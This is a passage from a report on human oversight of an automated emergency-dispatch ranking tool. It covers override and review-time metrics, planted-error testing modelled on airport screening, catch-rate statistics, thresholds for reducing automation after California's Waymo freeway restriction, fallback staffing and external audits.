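Callers fare almost equally badly in both cases, but the service should rely less on the tool in the first and more in the second, where the tool alone would have made only 2,000 errors and the dispatchers are nearly tripling that number. To tell the cases apart, the service could ask paramedics to judge a random sample of overridden calls against what the crews found, without knowing which category the tool had proposed. They should also judge some calls that nobody overrode, because those contain the errors that dispatchers missed. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be accurate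 or the dispatchers may have stopped checking.

Average review time can hide rushed checks. If dispatchers spend two seconds on half the calls and 58 seconds on the other half, the average is still the 30 seconds that the approval requires. The share of checks shorter than ten seconds is more useful, because a transcript takes about 20 seconds to read and very short times are therefore good evidence of poor checking. Long times are weak evidence of careful checking, since a dispatcher can open a transcript and look elsewhere, and dispatchers who know their review times are measured may leave the window open on purpose.

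Caseload per reviewer can give an earlier warning, because the number of calls may rise before anyone's habits change. Daily averages are misleading here too, because they hide busy hours. A thousand calls a day is about 42 an hour, which take 21 minutes to check. On a busy Friday evening with 120 calls in an hour, checking would occupy one dispatcher for the full hour. The service should therefore set its limit by the hour and count only the dispatchers at their desks, not everyone on the rota. A low caseload gives dispatchers time to check carefully, but they may still not do so, even on a quiet night shift.

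### Planted errors

An agency can measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers notice. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. It records whether the screener reports the item, and screeners who report it learn immediately that it was a test. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so the planted images also help keep screeners alert.

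In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport from 2015 to 2019. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect real ability.

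The scores also overstated screeners' performance, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than the 79% they found in the covert tests. Some planted images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. The average score rose over the four years, but it was unclear from the data whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

Comparing individual screeners takes many test images. At first, about 93 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. By the last six months it took 189, because most screeners scored so high that their scores differed little. For decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which would have required 324 images per screener in those six months.

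An agency can also run planted tests for years without getting usable results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that airports had sent incomplete results from planted images to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because their software was incompatible. TSA had also not analysed the results nationally. GAO had earlier found that at about half of the airports with body scanners, TSA staff reported no results from required checkpoint drills over roughly two years. TSA later fixed the reporting of planted-image results, then concluded in 2017 that the images keep screeners alert but are little help in designing training.

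The invented service should therefore name someone to receive the results and treat a month without results as a failed month. Actors can record test calls, which the software sends to dispatchers with a wrong category already filled in and removes once the dispatcher has decided. The service should never plant an error in a real call. Checking ten test calls a day would take about five minutes. The service also needs test calls with correct categories, because a dispatcher who changed every category would catch every planted error.

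Managers will want to pause the test calls when the control room is busy, so that real callers don't wait, but the service would then measure its dispatchers only when they had plenty of time. It could run the busy-hour tests in the simulator instead.

### What 45 out of 60 shows

In Ruth Calder's trial, dispatchers caught 17 of 20 planted cardiac arrests that the tool had ranked too low. Suppose she assumed from this that they would catch at least 80% of such errors in service, but in the first live test they caught 45 of 60, or 75%.

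That estimate is uncertain because 60 is a small sample. One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this gives 73.5% plus or minus 10.7 percentage points, or about 63% to 84%. Calder's 80% lies inside that range, so the test doesn't settle whether her assumption was right. A larger sample with the same catch rate could settle it:

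| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Is 80% inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 62.8% to 84.2% | Yes |
| 200 | 150 | 68.6% to 80.5% | Yes, barely |
| 400 | 300 | 70.5% to 79.0% | No |

If the share caught stayed at 75%, about 250 tests would be enough to put 80% outside the interval. At four planted cardiac arrests a day, that would take the service about two months.

Calder has to decide what to do in the meantime. If the tool ranks 100 cardiac arrests too low in every 100,000 calls, dispatchers would miss 20 of them at a catch rate of 80% and 25 at 75%. Across the whole interval, they would miss between 16 and 37.

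With 60 tests, any result from 42 to 54 caught doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 80%. Calder could require proof that it is above 80%, which would take at least 55. But dispatchers whose true rate was 85% would reach 55 only about one time in ten, so she would usually fail a control room that deserved to pass. If she instead waited for proof that the rate was below 80%, callers would bear the risk. A sensible compromise is to keep the tool running, have a second dispatcher check every call that mentions breathing or collapse, and continue testing.

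The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the planted calls are easier than real ones, as the airport's images seem to have been, the true catch rate is lower than the measured rate. If 20 dispatchers shared the 60 tests evenly, each took three, far too few to judge any of them individually.

### Thresholds for stepping down

Calder should set the thresholds for stepping down in advance, like the limits for the trial. She also has to check that the lower level would be safer. If dispatchers working alone with better questions misrank 2.5% of calls, and they check the tool as well as they did in the trial, the tool's own error rate would have to rise from 2% to about 4% before they did better without it.

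| What happens | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A call joins the queue without a click | The tool drops to "informs" | Any shift supervisor, at once |
| The tool's error rate passes 4% in a follow-up sample | The tool drops to "informs" | Calder, the same day |
| Dispatchers catch 41 or fewer of 60 planted cardiac arrests | A second dispatcher checks calls about breathing or collapse | Control room manager, the same day |
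| Dispatchers have less than 30 seconds for each check | On-call staff come in | Any shift supervisor, at once |

The last two responses do not change the level of automation. Overloaded dispatchers would have even more work if they had to rank every call themselves.

Like the shift supervisor, emergency officials can act at once under California's 2026 rules for driverless cars. They can have a company direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Raising the level again is less urgent, so in the invented service only Calder should be able to do it, and only with evidence that the cause of the reduction is gone.

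### California's restriction on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running cars without drivers on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure, and that another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

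The DMV regulates Waymo's cars but doesn't run them, so it could stop the freeway rides without having to provide a replacement. But an ambulance service that switches off its own tool still has to rank incoming calls.

Several features of the DMV's action would nevertheless suit an agency that runs its own tool. The DMV acted on warning signs, since Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It left Waymo's permit in place but added a freeway restriction. It also applied the restriction to the company's driverless-testing permit, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports, so Waymo couldn't continue the same driving as a test. US federal agencies that move troubled AI tools back to "pilot" status leave themselves able to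 keep using the tools in the same way.

Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before the restriction is lifted. Waymo went further than the order and paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Only a year earlier, the DMV had expanded the area where Waymo could operate, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported, and a regulator can more safely grant such expansions early if it can narrow them quickly.

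The DMV based its public explanation on a judgement about recurring incidents and gave no number. That can work for a regulator judging someone else's cars. Calder would be judging a tool she had approved herself, so she needs a number chosen in advance more than the DMV did.

The case also shows that a technical limit works only if the system can detect the condition it depends on. The California DMV (2025) proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside the conditions they were designed for. A car can use a map to stay off freeways, but it can avoid a new construction zone only if it receives notice of the zone or detects it. Barring all freeways is cruder than barring construction zones, but much easier to enforce. The dispatch tool has the same problem with its "clear line" condition. If the software can't reliably detect a bad line, the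 service should choose a cruder limit that it can enforce, such as letting the tool fill in categories only for calls from landlines.

### A fallback that works

Lowering the automation level helps only if staff can do the work. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company can move a system down a level without reassessing what the system can do, but an agency that does this still has to reassess what its staff can do.

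Suppose the dispatchers in the invented example have lost so much practice that they misrank 12% of calls without the tool. Even if they still caught half of the tool's errors, which is doubtful, its error rate would have to reach about 23% before switching it off reduced the total number of misranked calls. The service could still switch the tool off, but it would in effect have lost the ability to step down to a lower level of automation.

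To keep their skills, dispatchers could rank some live calls before seeing the tool's proposal. On one call in 20, the screen would hide the proposed category until the dispatcher had chosen one, then show both. The caller would still benefit from the tool, after a short delay. The service could also continuously measure how well its dispatchers rank calls unaided, which it needs for the 4% threshold.

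The fallback needs enough staff as well. If ranking a call without the tool takes 15 seconds longer than checking the tool's proposal, 1,000 calls a day need over four extra hours of dispatcher time. An on-call rota has to cover those hours. When London's partly manual system crashed in 1992, nobody had tested the backup with it. The invented service should switch its tool off without warning several times a year, including once on a busy shift with extra dispatchers standing by.

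The Australian Government standard covers ways to halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. If a tool in a control room has been misranking calls for an hour, switching it off doesn't move callers it ranked too low up the queue, so dispatchers have to recheck everyone still waiting.

### Outside checks

Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) said he would take the human out of the loop only where an agency managed risk very well. Five months earlier, in May 2026, the USDA inspector general's report *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* found that the department had "not fully implemented" the cybersecurity and governance controls that federal standards require for AI systems. One of the report's recommendations concerned the department's assessments of high-impact uses.

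That is a clear difference between policy and practice, but it concerns missing controls and doesn't show that a tool had gained authority or that anyone came to harm. A 2025 audit of the Department of Homeland Security had a similar limit. Biometric Update reported that the department had little evidence for its view that its AI use met federal requirements, and no formal process for checking the data in its mandatory AI reports. Outsiders who use the federal inventory to look for creep may therefore be relying on entries that nobody has validated.

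Audits are also too slow to replace measurements that an agency takes every month. The Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General examined the department's chat tools from October 2025 to February 2026, according to FedScoop, but the promised guidance on clinical use isn't due until April 2027. The office made three recommendations, and the head of the health service agreed with two and "in principle" with the third.

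An internal oversight office could respond faster if it had enough staff. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

Auditors learn more when they test performance themselves. The inspector general for Homeland Security has run covert tests at airport checkpoints, and in June 2015 the results led the department's secretary to order more training for every TSA screener and supervisor. According to GAO, TSA also decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its own covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably too high. It later hired a contractor to run independent tests.

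For the invented service, an outside auditor could search the full log for calls that moved without a click, watch a night shift and plant new recorded calls. If dispatchers caught 75% of the service's own planted errors but only 55% of the auditor's equally difficult ones, they had probably learned to recognise the service's test calls.
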